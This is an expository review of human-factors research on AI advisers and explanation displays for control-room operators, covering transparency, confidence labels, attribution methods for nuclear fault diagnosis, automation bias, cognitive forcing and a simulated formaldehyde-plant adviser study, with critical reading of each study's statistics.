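Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well people tell good plans from bad ones. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of good plans accepted, F is the share of bad plans accepted, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. With the basic display, H is 0.86 and F is 0.28, which gives a d′ of 1.66. With the fuller display, H is 0.91 and F is 0.27, and d′ rises to 1.95. (The study's own averages, calculated person by person, are 1.81 and 2.15.) Nearly all of this increase comes from accepting more good plans, so a plant manager who read only that transparency improved "sensitivity" might wrongly expect operators to catch more errors.

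A second measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is lower the more people lean towards agreeing with the machine. It fell from −0.25 to −0.36 in the same example. Students also trusted the Recommender more when they saw its calculation. The fuller display still improved their decisions, because wrongly rejecting a good plan is also an error. Judging by the acceptance and rejection rates, students chose the better vehicle on about 82.5 per cent of missions with the basic display and 86.5 per cent with the fuller one. They had chosen it in about 83 per cent of practice trials without advice, so the Recommender noticeably improved their choices only when it showed its calculation.

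Transparency may do little to help people reject bad advice because of how they use the display. A participant who reads only the graphs sees a complete calculation that supports Plan A. To find the error, they must compare the graphs with the map, and a missing symbol is easy to overlook. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether people failed to look at the relevant details or looked without understanding them, and recommended eye tracking to find out. A co-pilot may help operators by showing the raw trend beside each reason and marking relevant readings that were not used in the diagnosis.

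Results from other laboratories vary. In one of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people defending a base with uninhabited vehicles rejected more bad advice when the display was more transparent. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another vehicle experiment in which greater transparency had the opposite effect. Gegoff and three colleagues reported in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) that extra information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it.

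### Letting people choose the detail

If people overlook details that are always on the screen, they might pay more attention to details they have asked for. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty and then chose a basic or detailed display. In the second, 88 students started with the basic display and could open the details at any time.

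The students chose to open the details on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though doing so took almost no time. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never opened them and 16 always did. Students' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than when the display was fixed.

Students opened the details more often when a mission looked difficult, but the penalty for a mistake made little difference. They opened them on 40 per cent of high-risk missions, where an error cost them more of their bonus, and on 37 per cent of low-risk ones. A plant operator who behaved the same way would open the evidence for a puzzling diagnosis but not for a familiar one, even if a wrong response to the familiar one could cause a fire. A co-pilot should therefore probably show the main evidence automatically when a mistake would have serious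 consequences.

The researchers also combined six of their experiments that compared fixed displays. On average, more transparency led to faster decisions, lower workload, higher trust and more acceptance of good advice. It did not increase the rejection of bad advice, and it made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender. This is the strongest evidence from the vehicle task because it includes the two 2025 experiments, which had weaker results, but all of it comes from novices who had about two hours with the task.

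### Explaining the rules in advance

A designer can also explain how a system works before anyone uses it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this with an aid called Caskade, which advised students on how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. The students had learned a simple rule from the international collision regulations: turn right and pass behind the other ship. When a left turn was better, they often rejected Caskade's advice to make one.

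In the first of two experiments, 72 students learned from the instructions that Caskade took the rule into account along with safety and efficiency. They followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study without this explanation. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent in the earlier study. If the explanation caused both changes, it both increased the use of good advice and reduced the use of bad advice, which the vehicle displays did not do.

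The comparison is too weak to establish this. The researchers had changed Caskade's calculation as well as the instructions, and the two groups of students took part in different studies. Each student saw only four wrong turn recommendations. Elsewhere the paper gives the earlier rate for left turns as 63 per cent, which would mean there was no increase. The idea is still plausible, because an operator who knows that a co-pilot takes the written procedure into account may take its departures from that procedure more seriously. To test this, researchers would need to give the same co-pilot to two groups and explain its rules to only one.

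### Showing how confident the machine is

Confidence labels, which could be an easy way to tell people when to check advice, made little difference to students' decisions about plans in the 2024 vehicle experiment. Of the 131 students, 67 saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. They accepted about as many good plans and rejected about as many bad ones as students who saw no labels.

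The students used the labels, which made them more or less willing to agree with the Recommender but no better at telling a good plan from a bad one. When plans were labelled highly confident, students accepted 91 per cent of the good ones and rejected 64 per cent of the bad ones. When plans were labelled somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent of the good ones and rejected 74 per cent of the bad ones. The labels helped least where an error is hardest to suspect, because students accepted more than a third of the bad plans labelled highly confident.

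Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct, but some pilots rejected all of it, including advice that was right. In the vehicle task, advice with the lower label was still right 60 per cent of the time, so a person choosing between only two plans with no other evidence should accept it.

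A confidence figure is therefore most useful when it is low enough to change what the operator should do. In a plant, even a low figure may not be enough, because an operator who learns that a failed controller is only 40 per cent likely still does not know whether to suspect the valve, the sensor or the nitrogen supply. A co-pilot would help more by listing the other possible causes and a reading that would distinguish them.

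In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence, as a percentage, beside each recommendation. These students followed 75 per cent of its advice on turns, compared with 72 per cent for the others, and seeing the percentages did not significantly change their trust or how safely they steered. They followed wrong advice more often, at 61 per cent compared with 51, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

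The percentages Caskade displayed were poor guides to its accuracy. On the hardest problems it displayed 65 to 69 per cent confidence but was right only 58 per cent of the time. On the easiest it displayed 75 to 80 per cent and was always right. A student who took the figures literally would have trusted its advice too much on the hardest problems and too little on the easiest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing accurate confidence figures, but it gives plants a good reason to compare a co-pilot's stated confidence with its record before showing the figure to operators.

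Confidence may also matter more when people are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which graded alarms, with a step such as "potentially too high" before "too high", worked better than alarms with only two states. Participants in those experiments had a second task, whereas the students choosing vehicles could give each mission their full attention. Control-room operators during an upset are more like the participants with a second task.

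### How air traffic controllers judge a machine

Students in these experiments learn from the instructions what makes a good decision, whereas experts bring their own standards. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two computer agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, calculates plans for all the aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that limited what it could safely do. For Falcon, the display also showed the planned routes.

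The controllers tested the agents by comparing these choices with the ones they would have made. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed, since the difference in speed was only 12 knots, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They considered this "over controlling", though it was not necessarily unsafe.

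Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more to judge but were harder to interpret. The controllers became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake, such as failing to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Transparency helped them decide whether an agent deserved their trust, and they often decided that the agent fell short of good controlling. These findings are preliminary because Procter and colleagues report comments rather than error rates, and the controllers were watching the traffic without being responsible for it.

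Plant operators could judge a co-pilot in a similar way if it showed the readings it had selected as relevant and every step it proposed, in order. An experienced operator might notice that a plan to restore the methanol tank's pressure did not account for the pump, or that it would upset the reactor ten minutes later. A single instruction to open a valve gives the operator much less to criticise. The full plan must also be short enough to read during an upset, which will probably be difficult, judging by Falcon's display.

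Professional standards can also lead experts to reject good advice, much as training led the crew at Three Mile Island to cut back the emergency injection. A co-pilot whose plan breaks a familiar rule would have to show why the rule does not apply this time, using readings the operators can check for themselves.

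## Explaining a machine-learned fault diagnosis

The adviser in the vehicle experiments added up scores, so its designers could show the whole calculation on screen. A classifier trained on plant data uses thousands of numerical weights to turn hundreds of readings into a diagnosis, and no operator could follow that arithmetic. Designers therefore add an attribution method, which estimates how much each reading contributed to the diagnosis. Operators may use the result to catch a wrong diagnosis, or they may just find the diagnosis more convincing.

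### From 391 readings to a plant map

When something abnormal happens in a nuclear plant, operators compare the alarms and symptoms with the entry conditions of written procedures, and there may be hundreds of events to consider. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (2025) describes a system meant to narrow the choice. Shin, Kang and colleagues developed it at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, using a full-scope simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. They trained it on data from 425 simulated scenarios covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events, such as a leaking steam-generator tube.

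The system places 391 readings on a grid of 38 by 50 cells, with readings from the same part of the plant side by side. One layer of the grid holds the current values and another holds the change over the last five seconds. The grid resembles a small image, which suits a convolutional neural network, a type of model that finds local patterns. An abnormal event often disturbs only one part of the plant, so it tends to appear as a patch in the image.

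The network scores each of the 16 situations, and the highest score becomes the diagnosis. It was right 99.98 per cent of the time on 315 new scenarios, but these came from the same simulator and contained the same 15 events. The scores always add up to 1, so the network would still diagnose a fault outside the list as one of the 15 events or as normal operation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, then works backwards from the winning score. At each layer of the network, it divides a unit's relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. Repeating this back to the first layer gives every reading a relevance score. Shin and colleagues keep only the positive contributions so that operators don't have to deal with conflicting information.

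The raw scores can highlight equipment that has no obvious connection with the event. To filter out this equipment, the system uses a flow model, which represents the plant as stores and movements of mass and energy. For a tube leak, the model sets the flow through the leak to "high" and traces what this could affect, which produces a tree of possible paths through the plant. The system gives each component the relevance score of its highest-scoring reading, adds up the scores along each path, and shows only the path with the largest total.

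The operator sees the name of the event and a plant map with red markers, which are larger where relevance is higher. Selecting a component shows the trends of its most relevant readings.

In one test with a tube leak, the three main systems the attribution method identified were the steam generator, a low-pressure feedwater heater and the essential service water system, which supplies cooling water. The flow model removed the service water system, and the pressurizer appeared on the map instead. Shin and colleagues count this as a success because operators would not have understood what service water had to do with the leak.

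The map is easier to understand than the raw scores, but it shows less accurately what the classifier used. The filter hides any influence of service water readings on the diagnosis of a tube leak, even though that influence may mean the classifier has learned a quirk of the simulator that does not exist in a real plant.

A more serious problem is that the flow model starts from the diagnosis. Once the classifier has chosen "tube leak", the flow model traces the consequences of a tube leak and the map keeps the components that fit. If the real fault is something else, the operator still sees a physically sensible case for a tube leak. Leaving out negative contributions makes this worse, because an operator would need the readings that counted against the diagnosis to catch the error.

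Shin and colleagues also tested whether their attribution method had found the readings the classifier depended on. They replaced up to ten of the most relevant readings, one after another, with their normal values and measured how far performance fell. On a scale where 10 means no loss and a lower score is better, their method scored 9.38 and two alternatives scored 9.60 and 9.96. Their method did best, but the classifier still kept about 94 per cent of its performance on average. It could usually reach the same diagnosis from other readings. An operator who discovers that a highlighted sensor is faulty therefore cannot conclude that the diagnosis is wrong.

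The tests covered the classifier and the attributions, and no operators took part. Shin and colleagues call for a usability evaluation.

### Dividing the credit between two sensors

Other diagnostic systems, including some for nuclear plants, use attribution software called SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In a fault diagnosis, the members are the sensor readings, and the winnings are the rise in the fault probability that they produce together. The share of reading i is

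φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of readings, S is any group of readings that leaves out i, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the fault probability when the classifier has only the readings in S, so the last bracket is how much adding reading i changes that probability. The sum covers every possible group S. The fraction weights each group by the chance that exactly the readings in S come before i in a random ordering of all n readings.

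Suppose a classifier for the methanol tank uses only nitrogen flow and tank pressure to judge whether the nitrogen supply has failed.

| Readings available | Fault probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Flow only | 0.40 |
| Pressure only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

With two readings there are only two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. If flow comes first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30. If it comes after pressure, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.90, a gain of 0.60. Its share is the average:

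flow = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.45

pressure = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90, but they do not show how the readings work together. Flow alone adds 0.30 and pressure alone adds 0.20. The remaining 0.30 comes only from having both, and the formula divides it equally between them. An operator who sees two bars of 0.45 and 0.35 cannot tell that neither reading would be convincing by itself. The important sign at Three Mile Island was also a combination of two readings.

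For a large classifier of this kind, software can only estimate the formula's shares, because 391 readings form 2³⁹¹ groups, a number with 118 digits. Most classifiers also cannot run with a reading missing, so the software substitutes a value, such as a typical one from past data, and the choice of substitute can change the shares.

### A share is not a cause

The share of 0.45 describes how the classifier responds to the flow reading. If somebody set that reading to its usual value, the fault probability would fall from 0.90 to about 0.30, but the tank would be just as short of nitrogen. If the flow meter were broken and read low while nitrogen flowed normally, the classifier would give the false reading the same 0.45. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it cannot show whether a sensor is working or what made the pressure fall.

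A classifier also gives weight to whatever distinguishes one event in its training data from the others. In the Korean test, the temperature at the feedwater heater helped to identify the tube leak, but the heater did not cause the leak. If the researchers added another event with the same temperature pattern and retrained the classifier, the temperature might lose its importance even though nothing in the plant had changed. Duplicate sensors also share the importance of their measurement, so each may look unimportant even when that measurement decides the diagnosis.

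Attributions can still lead an operator to the right equipment. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated faults in the thrusters and reaction wheels that turn a spacecraft, so they knew the true fault in every case. They reported that SHAP and LIME, another common method, gave accurate attributions. An attribution is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but the operator still has to check what is happening there.

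Attributions may be more useful as input to an automatic check. Shin and Lee, in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, use a second classifier to assess from the pattern of relevance scores whether the first classifier's diagnosis can be trusted. If service water suddenly dominated the relevance scores for a tube leak diagnosis, such a check could warn the operator, whereas the plant map would leave the service water out. But the second classifier also learns from examples, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar faults as the first.

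### Diagnosing a spacecraft with and without explanations

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of explanations on a task that resembles control-room diagnosis. Engineers at Texas A&M University and their colleagues split 30 people into three groups and gave each group an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

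Participants performed better with explanations and reported more trust, awareness and confidence. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. However, with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

Dutta and colleagues measured the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken, so their results do not establish that participants rejected wrong advice more often. People can make more correct diagnoses by accepting more good advice, even if they follow as much bad advice as before. The students choosing vehicles did nearly that when they saw the adviser's calculation. To test whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, one would have to count the wrong recommendations that participants followed with and without explanations.

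A second experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of explanation from an agent called Daphne: verbal likelihoods, and numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications. Participants performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. This is encouraging because operators most need help when a diagnosis is uncertain. But the improvement could have come from the numbers, the justifications or both. Every session included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how participants would have performed without one.

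### Small average gains, and errors that remain

Explanations look less useful in larger collections of experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which people chose between set answers. People with AI advice and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people with AI advice alone. If people average 70 correct answers out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the smaller difference is about one more correct answer.

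Even that gain may be too high. It was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 (not statistically significant) in those with the lowest. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). Attributions did not differ significantly from other types of explanation, such as similar past cases. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one session can carry over to the next. The first Daphne-style experiment has this weakness because each person completed two sessions.

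A gain in accuracy does not mean that over-reliance has fallen. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, concluded that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that explanations which are too technical or too simple may strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. More effort spent on verification did reduce automation bias. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues) tested explanations in a card-free game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it, though people finished sooner and were often more accurate.

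Medical studies provide the closest parallel to the red markers on the plant map. University of Michigan researchers asked 457 clinicians to use X-rays and other information to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Some of those who received a model's diagnosis also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. According to the trade publication DOTmed, the biased models made clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps showing that a model had used irrelevant information did not restore their accuracy.

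This result weakens the case for simply removing the Korean system's filter. Leaving service water on the map would be more honest, but operators, like the clinicians, might not recognise it as a warning. They would probably need training in what such a marker means, or an automatic warning like the one Shin and Lee propose.

In another X-ray study, *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024), expertise did not protect people from wrong advice. The 220 physicians received correct or incorrect advice with one of two types of explanation. Local explanations concerned the particular image, as the plant map concerns a particular event, while global ones described how the AI worked in general. Local explanations helped mainly when the advice was correct. DOTmed reports that physicians were then right 92.8 per cent of the time with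 local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. With incorrect advice, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If explanations don't make people think about the evidence, a designer can try to make them think before the advice appears. This approach, called cognitive forcing, grew out of practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. A co-pilot might withhold its diagnosis of the falling pressure until the operator has chosen a likely cause from a list.

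*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with about 200 people recruited online. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, and it helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants liked the designs less, and tended to find the most effective ones the most frustrating. An operator annoyed by the question may learn to tap the first answer on the list.

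The benefit does not appear everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. An operator may also become attached to an early answer. The crew at Three Mile Island had already decided that the loop held too much water, and writing this down would not have corrected the mistake. It might have made a disagreement with a co-pilot more obvious, but the crew would still have needed a way to find out which diagnosis was right.

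Cognitive forcing takes time on every diagnosis, including the correct ones. If a co-pilot is right 95 times in 100 and answering the forcing question takes 20 seconds, operators spend more than half an hour per 100 diagnoses for a better chance of catching five errors. That is little time over a year, but a 20-second delay can matter in a fast upset.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people will use an explanation to verify advice if this takes less effort than working out the answer themselves and if the result is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice was easier than doing the task unaided.

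An operator cannot easily check a diagnosis from a list of Shapley shares. To judge a share of 0.45 for the flow reading, the operator would have to know whether a sound diagnosis should depend on that reading so heavily. A prediction about the plant is much easier to check. If the diagnosis is an empty nitrogen supply, the pressure in the supply pipe should be close to zero. A co-pilot can show that pressure reading and its normal range beside the diagnosis. The operator can then see in a few seconds whether the reading fits the diagnosis, whereas diagnosing the fault from the beginning might take several minutes.

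The reading an operator uses to check a diagnosis must be able to prove it wrong. Low tank pressure is easy to read, but it can't distinguish between an empty supply, a failed controller and a stuck valve. If possible, the reading should also come from a sensor the diagnosis didn't use, because a faulty flow meter's reading will seem to confirm any diagnosis based on it.

Romeo and Conti's finding that more verification effort reduces bias is compatible with this approach if designers make each check easy and operators then carry it out. A co-pilot could show the supply pressure and ask the operator to confirm that it is near zero before accepting the diagnosis. However, the AutoCAMS experiments showed that people sometimes look at a contradictory reading without taking in what it means, so operators will miss some errors even when the check is easy.

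### Weighing several causes

Tim Miller (2023) proposed a larger change, called evaluative AI. The machine presents evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of recommending one answer and defending it, and the person decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups this with cognitive forcing, because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. For the methanol tank, the display might look like this:

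| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed controller | Pressure is falling, but the valve command has not changed | None so far | Open the valve in manual; pressure should rise |
| Stuck valve | Nitrogen flow is low | The controller has not asked the valve to move | Command a small movement and watch the valve position |
| Empty nitrogen supply | Nitrogen flow is low | Supply pressure is normal | Ask a field operator to read the supply gauge |
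| Faulty pressure sensor | The alarm came from one sensor | A second sensor shows the same fall | Compare both trends |

Unlike the Korean plant map, this table shows the evidence against each cause, and an operator can see that low nitrogen flow does little to distinguish a stuck valve from an empty supply. However, the table takes longer to read than a single diagnosis, may omit the correct cause, and can still mislead the operator if its designer chooses the evidence badly. The approach has a good rationale, but it needs testing with operators under time pressure before a plant can rely on it to reduce errors.

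A newer UNIST design adopts part of the idea. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a screen that shows the leading diagnosis with a table of which procedure entry conditions are true or false. The screen also warns of suspect sensors and gives the time left before a trip. Operators can use the entry conditions to check the diagnosis quickly without relying on the classifier's relevance scores.

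The other possible diagnoses and their confidence levels appear only when the operator selects the most likely one. Many operators may never see them, since students in the vehicle experiments often left optional details closed. Showing the second most likely diagnosis from the start would take little space. Cho and Lee plan to test the design with operators in a simulator.

### What fits into ten minutes

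Suppose a plant will trip ten minutes after the first alarm. The crew needs two minutes to notice the problem and read the alarms and one minute to act, and the plant takes three minutes to respond. That leaves four minutes for diagnosis and checking, and other alarms will use up some of that time.

Comparing one or two readings with a prediction takes perhaps 20 seconds, so this check should be part of every diagnosis that could lead to a consequential action. The co-pilot can also ask for the operator's judgement before showing its diagnosis, if the operator can answer with a single tap and the alarms, trends and time remaining stay visible. It should never hold back a warning or block an action that gains time, such as slowing the pump. In an upset that leaves only two or three minutes, it should skip the question and show its diagnosis at once.

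Reading and discussing all four rows of the table could take two minutes or more, half the time available. During the upset, a crew can probably use no more than the two leading causes and one reading that distinguishes them. The full table suits slower problems, such as a leak that develops over a shift, where the crew has time to send someone to read the gauge. Instructors could also use it in simulator training that presents crews with wrong diagnoses.

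## An AI adviser tested in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser with people working against the clock to run the simulated formaldehyde plant with the methanol tank that loses pressure. In two of the three faults, people with the adviser acted about three minutes sooner than people without it. But they scored lower on questions about what was happening, which the researchers thought might be due to over-reliance on the adviser.

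### How the adviser chooses an action

The adviser combines a learned controller with an influence diagram, a network of plant readings, possible faults, operator choices and outcomes, linked by probabilities and costs. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built most of the tank's diagram from the physical equations of the process, so an engineer can inspect how the diagram works out tank pressure from nitrogen flow.

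To detect a fault, the diagram looks for observations that do not fit together. It calculates

conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …) ],

where each e is an observation. The top of the fraction is how often the observations would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often the diagram expects to see them together. A positive result signals a conflict.

Suppose the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and the flow is low 3.5 per cent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 3.3 per cent of the time, but the diagram puts the probability at only 1 per cent. The ratio is 3.3 and its logarithm is positive, so something is wrong. The next calculation includes a possible fault, such as a failed controller, with a prior probability of 1 per cent. If all three were unrelated, they would coincide 0.033 per cent of the time,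 but the diagram puts the probability at 0.9 per cent because a failed controller causes low flow. The logarithm of the ratio is now negative, so the fault explains the conflict and the adviser reports it.

The diagram then compares the possible actions:

expected utility of action a = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e).

Here h is an outcome, P(h | e) is its probability given the observations, and U(a, h) is its value, which is negative for a loss. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. Suppose the chance of losing the tank is 10 per cent with a nitrogen flow below 4 cubic metres an hour, 1 per cent between 4 and 7, and 6 per cent above 7. The expected losses are $100,000, $10,000 and $60,000, so the adviser recommends a flow of 4 to 7. It predicts ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps, so it can warn of trouble before an alarm sounds.

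The diagram works in ranges because finer divisions would make its probability tables too large to compute in time. The learned controller supplies an exact value. It learned by trial and error, scoring higher the closer it kept the plant's readings to their targets. For the failed pressure controller, the diagram recommended 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the learned controller proposed 5.6. If the proposal had been outside the range, the operator would have seen only the range.

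This check limits the harm from a bad proposal by the learned controller, and a similar limit could apply to actions a language model proposes. It does not protect against a mistake in the diagram. If the diagram showed the pressure controller as the cause when the nitrogen supply was empty, a proposed value of 5.6 would pass the check but would not help the tank.

The researchers considered it infeasible to model the whole plant, so they built one diagram for the two tank faults and a smaller one for the third fault. The test therefore included only faults that the adviser had been designed for.

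### Forty-eight people and three faults

The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many taking a master's degree in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked without the adviser and 25 with it. Both groups had written procedures on screen and an alarm list sorted by priority. The adviser group also had a suggestion box that displayed the fault, its likely consequences and the steps to take. After about an hour of training, each person ran three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. The plant had 80 alarms, including some irrelevant to the fault.

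In the first scenario, the pressure controller failed, as described earlier. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow the pump while it started. In the third, a temperature controller in the heat-recovery section failed, and manual adjustment did not work either. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating while many other alarms sounded, and call a supervisor, who sent a field operator.

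### Faster actions, similar endings

The researchers measured the time to the first action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and the time to the correction, such as setting the valve to the right value. Each group's averages come from 21 people.

| Scenario | First action, without adviser | First action, with adviser | Correction, without adviser | Correction, with adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
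| Pressure controller | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| Temperature controller | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

First actions were significantly faster with the adviser in both tank scenarios, but not in the third (p = 0.14). The difference in correction time was significant only in the nitrogen supply scenario. In the pressure controller scenario, the adviser group was 169 seconds ahead at the first action but only 80 seconds ahead at the correction (p = 0.07). Operators in that group switched to manual early but then took longer to finish, perhaps because the suggested value kept changing or because they were checking it against the procedure.

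The adviser probably saved time partly by warning people earlier, since it could display a suggestion before the first alarm, when the other group had no reason to act. An early warning without a diagnosis might have produced some of the same gain. The adviser also sped some people up more than others. In the pressure controller scenario, its users took a mean of 107 seconds to make their first action, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds, so some must have acted almost at once while others took several minutes.

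The third scenario was also difficult because the learned controller kept changing its recommended cooling temperature, in a wave-like pattern with abrupt steps. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report this in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, their analysis of the same experiment. A person who is also answering alarms cannot follow such a pattern the way a machine can. Participants followed the advice less precisely in this scenario and reported more workload. Abbas and colleagues suggest including human delay in the controller's training, which seems necessary for any co-pilot whose advice a person has to carry out. A controller trained that way might recommend one steady setting that is slightly worse in theory but much easier to use.

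Acting faster did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas and colleagues recorded whether each run ended safely, with air in the tank, with a shutdown or with an overheated reactor, and the results were nearly the same in both groups. The rating that Mietkiewicz and colleagues call "overall performance" reflects how quickly people cleared the main alarm compared with other participants, so a faster recovery scores higher even if a slower one would have been just as safe. The recorded times are better evidence than this rating, partly because accounts of the rating conflict. The preprint *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reported that it was higher without the adviser, while the journal version reports the opposite.

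### Less frustration, but not less workload

Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the adviser led to "a noticeable reduction in workload", but their questionnaire results do not support this. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59), nor did the ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or performance. Only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser (p = 0.02 on one test and 0.04 on another). Even that difference could be due to chance, because with six ratings there is about a one in four chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck.

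Lower frustration is still a plausible benefit, though it does not necessarily mean that operators work less hard. People without the adviser had to find the right procedure among those for 80 alarms, and could spend minutes on steps that did not help.

The researchers also cite a lower heart rate among adviser users as evidence of reduced workload. With usable data from 14 people without the adviser and 17 with it, the difference was borderline on one test (p = 0.05) and not significant on another (p = 0.09). Skin temperature and electrodermal activity, a measure of sweating that tends to rise with stress, did not differ significantly. Abbas and colleagues found both slightly higher with the adviser, which does not suggest that operators were calmer.

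A larger problem is that the researchers compared raw heart rates. Resting rates commonly differ between healthy adults by 20 beats a minute or more, so a few very fit people in one group could have produced the difference. Participants wore the watch for some minutes before the test to provide a baseline, and subtracting it would have removed much of this variation. The uncorrected heart-rate result is very weak evidence that the adviser reduced workload or stress.

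### Different questions for the two groups

The two awareness measures gave different results. On SART, in which participants rated themselves after each scenario, none of the ten ratings differed significantly. On SPAM, in which researchers asked questions during the scenario, the adviser group scored lower overall and on two of the three parts. Abbas and colleagues claim increased awareness in their abstract and conclusion but report a decrease in their results and discussion.

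SPAM can detect a loss of awareness that self-ratings miss. But the SPAM comparison is flawed because the groups answered different questions, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) print in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*. The three scores, called monitoring, planning and intervention, appear to match the questions in order.

| Score | Question without adviser | Question with adviser | Adviser group's result |
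|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which alarm should you verify first, and why? | What is the AI system about? | Lower (p < 0.01) |
| Planning | Why did the low-pressure alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Intervention | What will change after your action, and why? | The same | Lower (p < 0.01) |

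The monitoring scores are therefore not comparable, because one group had to pick out an important alarm and the other had to describe a piece of software. The adviser users still did worse on intervention, and that result is harder to dismiss because both groups answered the same question.

Timing could explain part of that difference. People without the adviser usually answered questions at about minutes 6, 8 and 12. Adviser users answered right after specific actions, and their first question could come as early as minute 2 (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). An adviser user who had just moved the valve had to predict what the pressure would do, whereas someone answering at minute 12 without the adviser may already have seen it recover.

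The scoring may also have introduced bias. Participants gave spoken explanations, and the data include a score for each explanation, typically from 1 to 5. An observer who can see the suggestion box knows the participant's group, and may expect someone using the adviser to understand less.

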